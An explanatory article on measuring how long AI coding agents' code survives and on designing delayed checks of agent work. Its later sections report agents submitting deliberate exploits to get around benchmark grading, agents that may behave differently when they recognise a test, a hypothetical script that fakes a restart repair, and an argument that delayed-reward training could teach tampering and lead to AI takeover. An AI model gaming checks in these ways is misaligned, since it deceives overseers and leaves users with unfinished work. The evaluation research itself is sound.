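A line's life starts when its pull request merges and ends when a later commit changes or deletes it. If the study ends first, the line is censored, meaning the researchers know only that it lasted at least until the study ended.

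The Kaplan-Meier curve estimates the share of lines still unchanged after t days:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over every day tᵢ up to t on which a line changed

Here, dᵢ is the number of lines that changed on day tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still unchanged and under observation just before that day. Suppose a study follows five lines.

| Days after merging | What happens | Lines under observation just before | Estimated share still unchanged |
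|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Line A changes | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 | The study ends for line B, which is unchanged | 4 | 80% |
| 30 | Line C changes | 3 | 80% × 2/3 = 53% |
| 60 | Line D changes | 2 | 53% × 1/2 = 27% |
| 150 | The study ends for line E, which is unchanged | 1 | 27% |

If the researchers assumed that line B would have lasted, they would get 2/5, or 40%. Leaving it out would give 1/4, or 25%. The Kaplan-Meier method counts line B for the 20 days it was observed and then drops it. This works as long as censored lines would have gone on to change at about the same rate as the others.

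Researchers usually compare two groups by reporting a hazard ratio. The hazard is the chance that a still-unchanged line changes at a given moment. If 10 in every 10,000 unchanged human lines change today, a hazard ratio of 0.8 means that 8 in every 10,000 unchanged agent lines change. When the ratio stays constant, the surviving share of agent lines equals the human share raised to the power of the ratio. If 70% of human lines last six months, a ratio of 0.8 gives 0.70^0.8, or 75%, for agent lines, and a ratio of 1.5 gives 59%.

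A ratio below 1 therefore means agents' code lasts longer. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

Xia and Miller estimated a hazard ratio of 1.11, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.45. Their raw counts seem to favour the agents, with 75.8% of agents' lines and 65.6% of human lines unchanged at the end, but the agents' lines were newer. The hazard ratio also compares lines only with others in the same repository.

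### Nine choices that can change the result

*Revisiting*, by Rahman and colleagues, measured the same code in many ways. The study covered 2,802 pull requests that added 854,139 lines to 215 repositories and were merged before August 2025. The researchers followed those lines until the end of 2025. They treated GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as human-supervised agents, and analysed Devin separately because developers delegate whole tasks to it.

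The nine choices are how to track a line of code, which files to include, what to count as one unit, what counts as a change, how to classify the reason for it, whether to compare code only within a repository, how long to watch, how to identify who made the change, and how to calculate the uncertainty.

As with static analysis warnings, a tracker that relies on line numbers mistakes moved lines for changed ones. In a manual check of about 300 lines, only 35.9% of the changes recorded by line number were real, compared with 98.7% for a better tracker that follows the line itself. Tracking by line number added more false changes to human code than to Devin's, which lowered Devin's hazard ratio from 1.29 to 0.99 on the same sample of lines.

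Repositories also contain third-party code and files that a tool generates. Regenerating a file can change all its lines at once. In this dataset, 96% of the lines in third-party and generated files came from human pull requests, most of them from a single file. Excluding these files lowered the share of human lines that changed during the study from 46.5% to 25.0%, and raised the hazard ratio for both groups of agents from just under 0.4 to about 0.9.

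The choice of unit matters because a few pull requests are very large. One Devin pull request added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and only 4.8% of them changed. Devin's ratio was 0.90 when each line had equal weight, 1.19 when each pull request did, and 1.56 when each block of consecutive added lines did. All three ratios are valid, but for different questions. A maintainer who wants to know what to expect from the next pull request needs the one that weights pull requests equally.

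The same problem affects Kraishan's measure, the number of later commits per 100 changed lines. The median pull request has 495 changed lines for Claude Code and 52 for people. If each of these pull requests had three later commits, Claude Code's would score 0.6 and the human one 5.8. The actual medians were 0.5 and 5.3, so the difference in size could account for nearly all of Claude Code's apparent advantage. The difference in the raw number of later commits was negligible.

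A study must also decide whether to count every edit as a change. In one repository, a commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, and only 17 of the edits altered the code's structure. Counting only structural changes never reversed the direction of a clear result, but it sometimes affected whether a difference was large enough to detect.

To find out why code changed, researchers often search commit messages for keywords. *Will It Survive?* matched whole words only, but also tested a looser search that accepted keywords inside longer words. The looser search found "auth", a keyword for security work, inside "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits. This raised the share of preventive maintenance for agents' code from 3.9% to 29.7%. In the *Revisiting* paper, language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and much better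 than keyword rules did.

Comparing code across repositories can make a difference between projects look like a difference between authors. Suppose a fast-moving project changes 60% of its lines in a year and a quiet one changes 20%, whoever wrote them. If 90% of an agent's lines are in the fast project and 90% of the human lines are in the quiet one, 56% of the agent's lines change but only 24% of the human lines do. In Rahman and colleagues' data, Devin's code appeared in only 31 of the 215 repositories, so they also compared lines within each repository.

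The observation window affects which code is in the study. Requiring at least eight months of follow-up raised Devin's ratio from 0.90 to 1.70 because it excluded 142 pull requests, including the enormous one. Following the remaining pull requests for only five months gave 1.72, so the extra time did not cause the increase.

The length of the window can matter too. In *Will It Survive?*, the ratio for all agents was 1.01 in the first two weeks and 0.65 after day 90. A study as short as Popescu and colleagues' would have missed the period when agents' code did best.

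The rule for identifying who made a change had a smaller effect. People made 87.7% of the commits that changed agents' lines if only the named author counts, and 83.7% if commits that name an agent as co-author count as the agent's.

### Why half a million lines can be weak evidence

The remaining choice, how to calculate the uncertainty, decided the result for Devin. If a developer runs a formatting tool that changes 5,000 of an agent's lines, a model that treats lines as independent counts one person's decision in one project as 5,000 pieces of evidence that the agent's code doesn't last.

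Statisticians call the resulting loss of information the design effect. With m lines in each repository and a correlation of ρ between lines in the same repository, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0, the lines are independent and the design effect is 1. If ρ is 1, every line in a repository behaves identically, so the whole repository provides only as much information as one line.

Suppose a study covers 200 repositories with 1,000 lines each, and lines in the same repository have a modest correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.2, or about 201, so the 200,000 lines carry as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. The standard error, which determines the width of the confidence interval, grows by the square root of 201, or about 14. For a hazard ratio of 0.90, an interval of 0.87 to 0.94 would widen to 0.52 to 1.57. The study would no longer show a clear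 difference, because the wider interval includes both large decreases and large increases in the hazard.

Real repositories vary greatly in size, so researchers usually account for the dependence within each repository by estimating clustered standard errors directly. For Devin's lines, this raised the standard error from 0.008 to 0.38. By the same arithmetic, the 466,390 Devin and human lines in that comparison provided only about as much information as 200 independent lines.

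Rahman and colleagues then combined the choices that affect survival into 88 analyses, or specifications, with 22 across repositories and 22 within them for each group of agents. Each cell below gives the number of analyses in which agents' code changed later than human code, showed no clear difference, or changed sooner.

| Code and comparison | Lines treated as independent | Errors clustered by repository |
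|---|---|---|
| Human-supervised, across repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
| Human-supervised, within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, across repositories | 5 / 2 / 15 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

Across repositories, 15 of the 22 analyses show Devin's code changing sooner when each line is treated as independent, but only 3 do with clustered errors. To see how many such results chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the labels of the pull requests 500 times and repeated the analyses. About 35% of the shuffles gave at least three "sooner" results, but fewer than 1% gave as many "later" results as the human-supervised agents had.

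### What holds under every choice

Code from human-supervised agents tended to last longer than human code. The hazard ratio was below 1 in 42 of the 44 analyses, and the two exceptions used both blocks of lines and the unreliable line-number tracking.

Most of this evidence comes from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change than human lines in the same repositories. The other three agents showed no clear difference when the researchers analysed them separately. Cursor had only 44 pull requests. Its ratio was 1.81 in *Will It Survive?* but 0.38 in the later paper, which used a different tracker and gave each line equal weight.

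The study found no statistically significant difference between Devin's code and human code once the researchers clustered the standard errors. That doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long, because with only 31 repositories to compare, the study could reliably detect a difference only if Devin's lines changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate.

The data also don't show that agents' code needs more defect fixes. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimated that fixes made up 23% to 26% of the commits that changed code, whether agents or humans had written it. Xia and Miller instead measured how often each line was fixed, and found a rate 49% higher for agents' code. When Rahman and colleagues applied that design to their own data, the ratio of agents' rate to humans' was 1.37 with labels from language models and 0.68 with keyword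 rules, and neither was clearly different from 1. Xia and Miller's finding still deserves weight, because their classifier agreed closely with human labels in a check of 100 commits.

They also repeated the other published designs as closely as their data allowed. Using Popescu and colleagues' design, they again found that lines written by Devin and Claude Code changed sooner than human-written lines, but that lines written by Copilot and Codex did not. When they compared code within the same repository, only Copilot's differed from people's, and it lasted longer. The differences Kraishan found between agents and people also disappeared once they accounted for the repository.

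This shows that a single choice can change a published result. But measurement may not explain the whole conflict, because the studies also covered different projects. Popescu and colleagues deliberately included obscure repositories, where most agent pull requests are, while Rahman and colleagues kept only established projects with releases and at least two contributors. Agents' code could last longer in one setting than in the other. All of this evidence also concerns merged code, most of it written by agents that now have successors.

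### Who changes the code afterwards?

Studies also disagree about who maintains agents' code. Sawada and colleagues found that people made 83.2% of the later commits to files that agents had created. *Who Finishes the Job?* found that most of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests came from the agent that had opened the pull request.

Both can be true, because fixes are only a small part of later work. In the *Revisiting* paper, agents made 25.5% of the follow-up pull requests to Devin's code within 30 days, and 13.3% of those to code from human-supervised agents. Devin itself made 85 of the 88 agent commits that changed its code.

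People did most of the maintenance in that dataset under every choice that Rahman and colleagues tried, but this may not hold everywhere. Xia and Miller found that, of the agent-written lines that were later changed or deleted, agents made the change in nearly half. The share was also close to half for lines changed by bug fixes. They chose projects with sustained agent use and followed them until May 2026. Agents may have taken on more of the maintenance by then, or they may do more of it in projects that use them heavily.

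How soon an agent returns to its own code after a merge is useful evidence about unfinished work. Devin typically returned after 2.8 days, compared with 42 days for Copilot. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of Devin's return commits and found that seven continued the same feature or fix, while another seven were the next item in a series of similar pull requests. In the first seven cases, the task continued after the merge, although the developer may have planned the work in stages.

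### A checklist for reading these studies

Rahman and colleagues give ten recommendations, which a reader can also use to check a published figure:

1. Follow the line itself instead of its number, and compare the result with a second tracker.
2. Remove third-party and generated files, keep all the lines of each pull request, and report results per line and per pull request.
3. Separate rewrites and deletions from changes of formatting.
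4. Check the classifier of reasons against human labels.
5. Compare code within repositories, and state how small a difference the study could detect.
6. Cluster the errors by repository.
7. State the observation window and which code it excludes.
8. State how the study identified and counted the people and agents who made later changes.
9. Check whether the hazard ratio changes over time.
10. Publish the results of every reasonable combination of choices.

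The second, fifth, sixth and seventh choices matter most for survival. Each by itself changed Devin's estimate or the conclusion about it.

### What does survival mean for unfinished work?

Even a perfect measurement would show only whether someone changed the code. Suppose researchers returned to the invented export feature after a year.

| Part of the export code | What happened | The study records | What it means |
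|---|---|---|---|
| Password function that ignores the password | Nobody touched it | Survived | Unfinished and neglected |
| PDF function that only raises an error | A developer wrote a working version | Changed | Unfinished work completed |
| Code that lists the invoices | Customers used it every day without trouble | Survived | Sound |
| Code that adds up the totals | A developer added a second currency | Changed | Sound work extended |

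Repairing the PDF function lowers the survival rate of the agent's code, while the agent's worst line raises it. Omissions are even harder to see, because there is no line to track. If the agent had written no PDF function, a developer could add one later without changing any of the agent's lines.

A study of whole files would at least record that addition. Sawada and colleagues classified 21.8% of the later commits to agents' files as new features, compared with 15.1% for human-written files. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of the later commits to agents' files and 16.8% of those to human-written files. The researchers suggest that agents' code often lacks some of what the project required. That is possible, but the company may also have thought of the new feature only after the agent had finished. To tell the difference, someone would have to compare each addition with the original request.

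They also warn against treating little maintenance as a sign of quality. Developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and some of the files may never run in production. The password function could last for years for either reason.

Bug fixes are better evidence that the original code was wrong, although they reveal only faults that someone noticed. In Xia and Miller's data, bug-fixing commits changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of humans' lines within 180 days. Such fixes are too rare to affect the overall survival rate much, so two projects with the same survival rate could have very different numbers of defects.

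Xia and Miller also found that agents' code changed sooner, relative to human code, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. Each ten-percentage-point increase in unreviewed pull requests was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. Review may catch unfinished work before the merge, but projects that review more may also differ in other ways, such as the tasks they give agents.

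A more direct study would sample surviving lines at random, check whether anyone runs them, and test them against the original request. This could show how much of the surviving code works and how much has merely been left alone.

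## What makes delayed checks hard to run and to trust?

Researchers who look back through a repository have to guess why someone changed a line or left it alone. An evaluator can avoid much of this guesswork by deciding before the agent starts what to test and when, and then saving the agent's version. Suppose the invoicing company does this for the export feature and schedules the check for 90 days after the agent stops. It will still run into several problems, and every remedy has a drawback.

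### New models arrive before the results

The agent's model will probably have a successor by day 90. For any of these 2026 models, a 90-day check that began on launch day would have ended after its successor came out.

| Model | Released | Successor | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | Opus 4.8, 28 May | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Opus 5.5, 22 September | 60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Fable 5.2, 9 November | 69 |
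| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 75 |

The OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long products stay available. The Fable dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* and *Claude Platform release notes*. The Opus dates are estimates based on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the earliest date each model may retire. For both Fable models, that date is exactly a year after launch, and the table uses the same interval for Opus.

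Most models remain available for a while after a successor appears, but OpenAI shut down GPT-5.3 Chat 160 days after releasing it. A 90-day study that began more than 70 days after the release would have outlasted the model. A harness can also drop a model before the model's developer retires it. In early 2026, GitHub (2026) was removing an older model from its Copilot assistant and suggested Claude Opus 4.6 as a replacement. By July, GitHub had scheduled Opus 4.6 for removal on 1 September, although Anthropic still offered it.

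The evaluator's own tools can also disappear or change before a delayed check. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, which developers used to test models, to close on 30 November 2026. Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects the "temperature" setting, which controls how random a model's output is, so a researcher who repeats an old request may get an error.

The evaluator can still run the delayed check, because testing a saved repository doesn't require the model that wrote it. Problems arise when the evaluator wants more runs, or a fair comparison with a newer model. The best remedy is to finish all the agent runs at the start and save each repository with its transcript and software environment. If a later task needs an agent, the evaluator can use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can keep. Finishing the runs early means paying for all of them before knowing whether the design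 works, and the open-weight model may be weaker than the agents customers use by then.

Results for an old model are still useful if they show which early signs predict later failure. If restart tests predicted the 90-day failures of three successive models, a reviewer would have some reason to trust a restart test of the fourth. Finding out whether they did would require repeating the 90-day study for each of the three models.

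### Simulated delay and real waiting

Simulating the delay gives an answer before the next model arrives, and for some faults it works better than waiting. In *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) had eight models each build 12 business products from scratch, three times each. One product was a scheduling tool modelled on Calendly, and 18 of its 24 versions offered appointments during the hour that is skipped when the clocks go forward. A 90-day wait starting in June would end before the clocks next go forward, but an evaluator can find the fault in seconds by changing the server's clock.

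In 22 of the 24 online shops, two customers who checked out at the same moment could both buy the last item. On a quiet site this might not happen for months. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that future evaluations use simulated users to put finished products under sustained load, for example by having several shoppers compete for the same stock.

Only a real wait can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. A sensible compromise is to simulate the delay for every version and keep a small sample running for the full 90 days. Each new problem found in the sample can then become a simulated event. The sample will still miss most rare faults. If a fault affects one version in a hundred, a sample of 50 has only about a 39% chance of including an affected version.

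### Changes from outside

If large exports fail on day 90, the cause may be the agent's temporary timeout or a new release of the library that writes the files. The evaluator can run the saved version with its original libraries and then with the current ones. If exports fail only with the current ones, something outside the agent's code has changed. The agent may still share the blame, since a careful programmer might have set the project to keep using the old release.

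A reference version, such as the developers' own solution, shows how much damage to expect from outside changes. Let A be the share of checks that the agent's version passes and R the share that the reference version passes, on day 0 and day 90. The agent's extra loss is

(A₀ − A₉₀) − (R₀ − R₉₀)

If the agent's version drops from 90% to 78% and the reference from 95% to 88%, the agent's version has lost 5 percentage points more than the reference (12 − 7). This calculation assumes that outside changes affect both versions equally, which is wrong if only one of them uses the new library. The comparison takes little extra work on a benchmark that comes with the developers' solution, but a company would have to build the feature twice.

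The reference version also helps when the test harness changes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organization significantly upgraded its harness for the benchmark in February 2026. An agent tested in January and again in March could score differently because of the upgrade alone.

Some tests fail at random even when nothing has changed. Evaluators often rerun a failed test and accept a pass, but this can hide an intermittent fault, such as one that sometimes sells the last item twice. It is safer to run the test equally often on both versions and compare how often each fails. A fault that appears in one run out of ten has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, but this takes 20 times as much testing. If the company has deliberately changed its requirements, the evaluator has to drop the outdated tests, as Pan and colleagues did.

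Repairs are the hardest outside change to handle. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt describes a setup in which a planning agent reviews each piece of work and adds a new task for anything missing. If the invoicing company used this setup, PDF export might work by day 90, and the check would not show that the agent had left it unfinished. The evaluator should test a frozen copy to find out what the agent left undone and, for the live version, record when each gap was closed and by whom. Both are needed because the frozen copy has no real customers and results from the live version depend on the whole team.

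Sometimes the evaluator has to prompt the repair. A reviewer who discovers on the first day that password protection doesn't work can't leave customers' invoices exposed for three months to see whether anyone notices. The company has to fix it at once, and evaluators can then follow that gap only in the frozen copy.

### Accepted changes and chosen tasks

Researchers who follow code in public projects usually start with changes that someone accepted. If reviewers are stricter with agents than with people, starting there can reverse the comparison between the two. In the invented example below, reviewers catch 30 of the agent's 40 unfinished changes but only 5 of the 20 from people, so the accepted changes include 10 unfinished ones from the agent and 15 from people.

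| | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Unfinished when submitted | 40 | 20 |
| Accepted in total | 70 | 95 |
| Accepted although unfinished | 10 | 15 |
| Unfinished share of accepted changes | 14% | 16% |

The agent leaves work unfinished twice as often, yet its accepted changes look slightly better. The figures after acceptance are correct and useful to someone who inherits the code, but they reflect the work of both the agent and its reviewers. An evaluator who wants to judge the agent alone has to follow every attempt from the start, including the rejected and abandoned ones, and test those in a private copy. This requires access to sessions that companies rarely publish.

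Agents and people also get different tasks, and the mix varies by product. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) classified about 14,000 messages that software engineers sent to coding agents in JetBrains programming tools. Bug fixes and new features made up about 45% of the messages, compared with 94% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The rest included questions about the code, planning and reviews. Three public collections of sessions had different mixes. Slinko and colleagues warn that the mix shifts as products and models change, so a year-old comparison may no longer match how people use the product.

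The best remedy is for the company to list its tasks and then randomly assign each one to an agent or a person. But this removes developers' judgement about what to delegate, which is part of how agents perform in practice. Agents will get some tasks that no sensible developer would have given them, so they may do worse than in ordinary use. Comparing agents' tasks afterwards with similar ones done by people is easier and keeps developers' judgement, but it can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

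### How many pairs does a delayed check need?

Suppose an evaluator wants to repeat SWE-Maintain's paired comparison, in which an agent attempts each later task from its own code and from the developers' code. Pairs with the same result cancel out, so the number needed depends on how often the results differ:

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − e²)]² / e²

Here, n is the number of pairs, d is the share of pairs with different results, and e is the difference in success rates that the evaluator wants to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size e.

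Suppose the agent succeeds only from the developers' code in 12.5% of pairs and only from its own in 7.5%. Then d is 0.20 and e is 0.05, and

n = [1.96 × 0.447 + 0.84 × 0.444]² / 0.0025 ≈ 625

The table gives the number of independent pairs for other values.

| Difference to detect | 10% of pairs differ | 20% differ | 40% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 76 | 154 | 311 |
| 5 points | 311 | 625 | 1,252 |
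| 2 points | 1,958 | 3,918 | 7,838 |

A delayed study needs to start with more than 625 pairs, because some won't last. If the company deletes or replaces a fifth of the features before day 90, the evaluator needs about 780 pairs at the start to end up with 625. Pairs from the same repository also tend to resemble one another. With ten pairs per repository and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect from the previous section is 1.9, so the study needs about 1,190 pairs from 119 repositories instead of 625 pairs.

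Extra runs of the same task are a poor substitute for more repositories. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* has 288 runs, but they cover only 12 products, with 24 runs each. If runs on the same product had a correlation of 0.3, the 288 runs would provide about as much information about products in general as 36 independent runs.

Long tasks make this many runs expensive. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single run of its benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars. Even at an assumed $100 per run, 625 pairs of runs would cost $125,000. A smaller team could use about 154 pairs, enough to detect a 10-point difference, but it would probably miss a real loss of 5 points. Scoring partial progress instead of pass or fail may also reduce the number of runs needed, if the evaluator can justify how each part of the task is weighted.

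### When agents game the check

An agent can pass a check without doing the work, and a long session gives it more time to find a way to do this. Desai and colleagues looked for such cases in 20 large projects, such as building a C compiler, with time limits of two to ten hours. They ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each project. They then used a model to help examine all 1,300 runs for attempts to get around the grading.

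The paper reports that the agent took at least one step towards such an exploit in 179 runs (13.8%). In 132 of these (10.2% of all runs), it submitted work that contained a deliberate exploit. Cheating accounted for 15.4% of the 526 failed runs that the researchers analysed in more detail. These runs come from only half the projects and include no successes, so 15.4% isn't a rate for the whole benchmark.

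None of the 132 exploits earned credit. This is encouraging, but it covers only exploits that the audit identified. An exploit that passed the grading and escaped the audit would count as a legitimate success, and Desai and colleagues describe their exploit rates as lower bounds. GPT-5.5 submitted an exploit in 26.0% of its 200 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%, so weak grading could easily rank models in the wrong order.

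Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found in its own tests that newer models exploited benchmarks far more often than older ones, though GPT models didn't show the same increase. A stricter harness cut Claude Opus 4.8's score on one benchmark from 91% to 82%. Cursor also found that agents could access known fixes, a particular risk when evaluators build delayed checks from a project's past. Waiting for new requests lowers this risk because their solutions haven't been published when the agent does the original work.

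Agents can also game delayed checks. If the export agent knew that the evaluator would restart the server, it could add a script that resets the timeout to ten minutes at every start. The large export would then pass the restart check, although the agent had repaired nothing. Evaluators should tell the agent that its repair must survive restarts and heavy use, since that is a fair requirement. They should keep the exact checks secret and vary them. Secret checks take work to maintain, and outsiders can't easily verify them.

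Agents might also behave differently when they recognise a test. One agent in *SWE-Marathon*, while planning an exploit, wrote "Thankfully, it's automated grading". This shows that an agent can take the grading into account, but not how often agents do so. The audit couldn't detect an agent that realised it was in a benchmark but didn't say so. Greenblatt suspected from Anthropic's published tests that Claude Mythos Preview was more aware of its situation than earlier models, though he called his comments on that model speculation.

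To measure the effect, an evaluator could randomly assign runs of the same tasks to two settings, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like an ordinary company repository. If agents left less undone in the benchmark setting, benchmark results would overstate how well agents work for customers. Building a convincing company repository takes a lot of work, and the agent may still recognize it as a test. Checking a random sample of real sessions removes the need for an imitation, but the evaluator then loses control over the tasks.

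### Should agents be trained on delayed results?

Greenblatt argues in the Redwood Research essay that using delayed checks in training, to reward agents for work that lasts, could backfire. Training reinforces whatever looks good when the reward is decided. If that happens after 90 days, a gap that stays hidden for 90 days earns the reward just as a sound repair does. A capable model could learn "long-lasting tampering" to influence the later judgement. Greenblatt's larger worry is that this could end with AIs seizing control as models get more capable and the delays get longer, though he says the argument has many complexities and caveats.

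Training on delayed results could still help. Rewarding work on the day it is submitted already favours gaps that stay hidden for a day, and a longer wait would expose many of them. The delay would help if doing lasting work is easier for the model than hiding gaps for longer. That may often be true for ordinary software faults, but no experiment described here has tested it.

The stronger argument for keeping delayed checks out of training is that a check tends to become less informative once someone optimises against it. Greenblatt saw signs of this without any training. When his system used regular reviews to decide what its agents should work on, reviewers seemed to become somewhat worse at judging the project's quality. He suspects the work had adapted to one kind of review and that the adaptation carried over to a slightly different kind.

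A company that uses delayed checks only for measurement gives up a training signal that might reduce temporary fixes. It could instead train on some checks and reserve others for measurement. If an agent trained on restart checks also left fewer problems for a reserved set of later tasks, its repairs probably improved. If only the restart results got better, the agent just learned to make fixes that still work after a restart. The reserved set will still lose some value if the company keeps using those results to choose which model to release.

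### How the later work is delivered

The way an evaluator hands out later requests can also affect the result. Slinko and colleagues developed SWE-TaskFlow, a method that turns a single benchmark task into a conversation. They split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three successive requests, without changing the code, the overall requirements or the final tests. With four models and three runs per condition, splitting roughly doubled the cost but produced no stable change in the share of tasks solved. The researchers ran no significance tests, so a modest effect on success remains possible.

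The extra cost means a delayed study can reliably detect only larger differences. If each run costs twice as much, a budget for 625 pairs pays for about 312, and the smallest difference the study can reliably detect rises from 5 points to about 7. In return, the evaluator can run the tests after each request and find out when the work went wrong.

Rewriting a task could also lose information. To separate that from the effect of splitting the task across messages, Slinko and colleagues gave three of the models the same three pieces of text in a single message. Evaluators who run delayed checks could use the same control to tell whether an agent fails a later request because it came later or because it was poorly worded.

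SWE-TaskFlow also includes a score for how closely a benchmark resembles real use. It compares session lengths, types of request and the order in which requests follow one another. If S_L, S_T and S_R are the similarities on a scale from 0 to 1, then

score = 100 × (S_L × S_T × S_R)^(1/3)

Split tasks scored 59.6 against the longer JetBrains sessions, and adding questions about the code raised the score to 77.8. But matching typical use leaves less room for rare requests, such as a command that deletes data, and these may matter most. Slinko and colleagues recommend testing them separately.

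Their requests are fixed in advance, so every agent gets the same ones and an evaluator can compare results in pairs. But a fixed request can't respond to what the agent did. If the export agent never built PDF export, a real customer would complain about that before asking for PDFs by email. A simulated customer could complain too, but two agents might then get different requests, and the comparison would no longer be exact. Slinko and colleagues suggest combining a fixed core of tasks with a smaller set that uses simulated users. For the export feature, the fixed core could include the email request, and in the smaller set a simulated customer could try an export first and report whatever failed.
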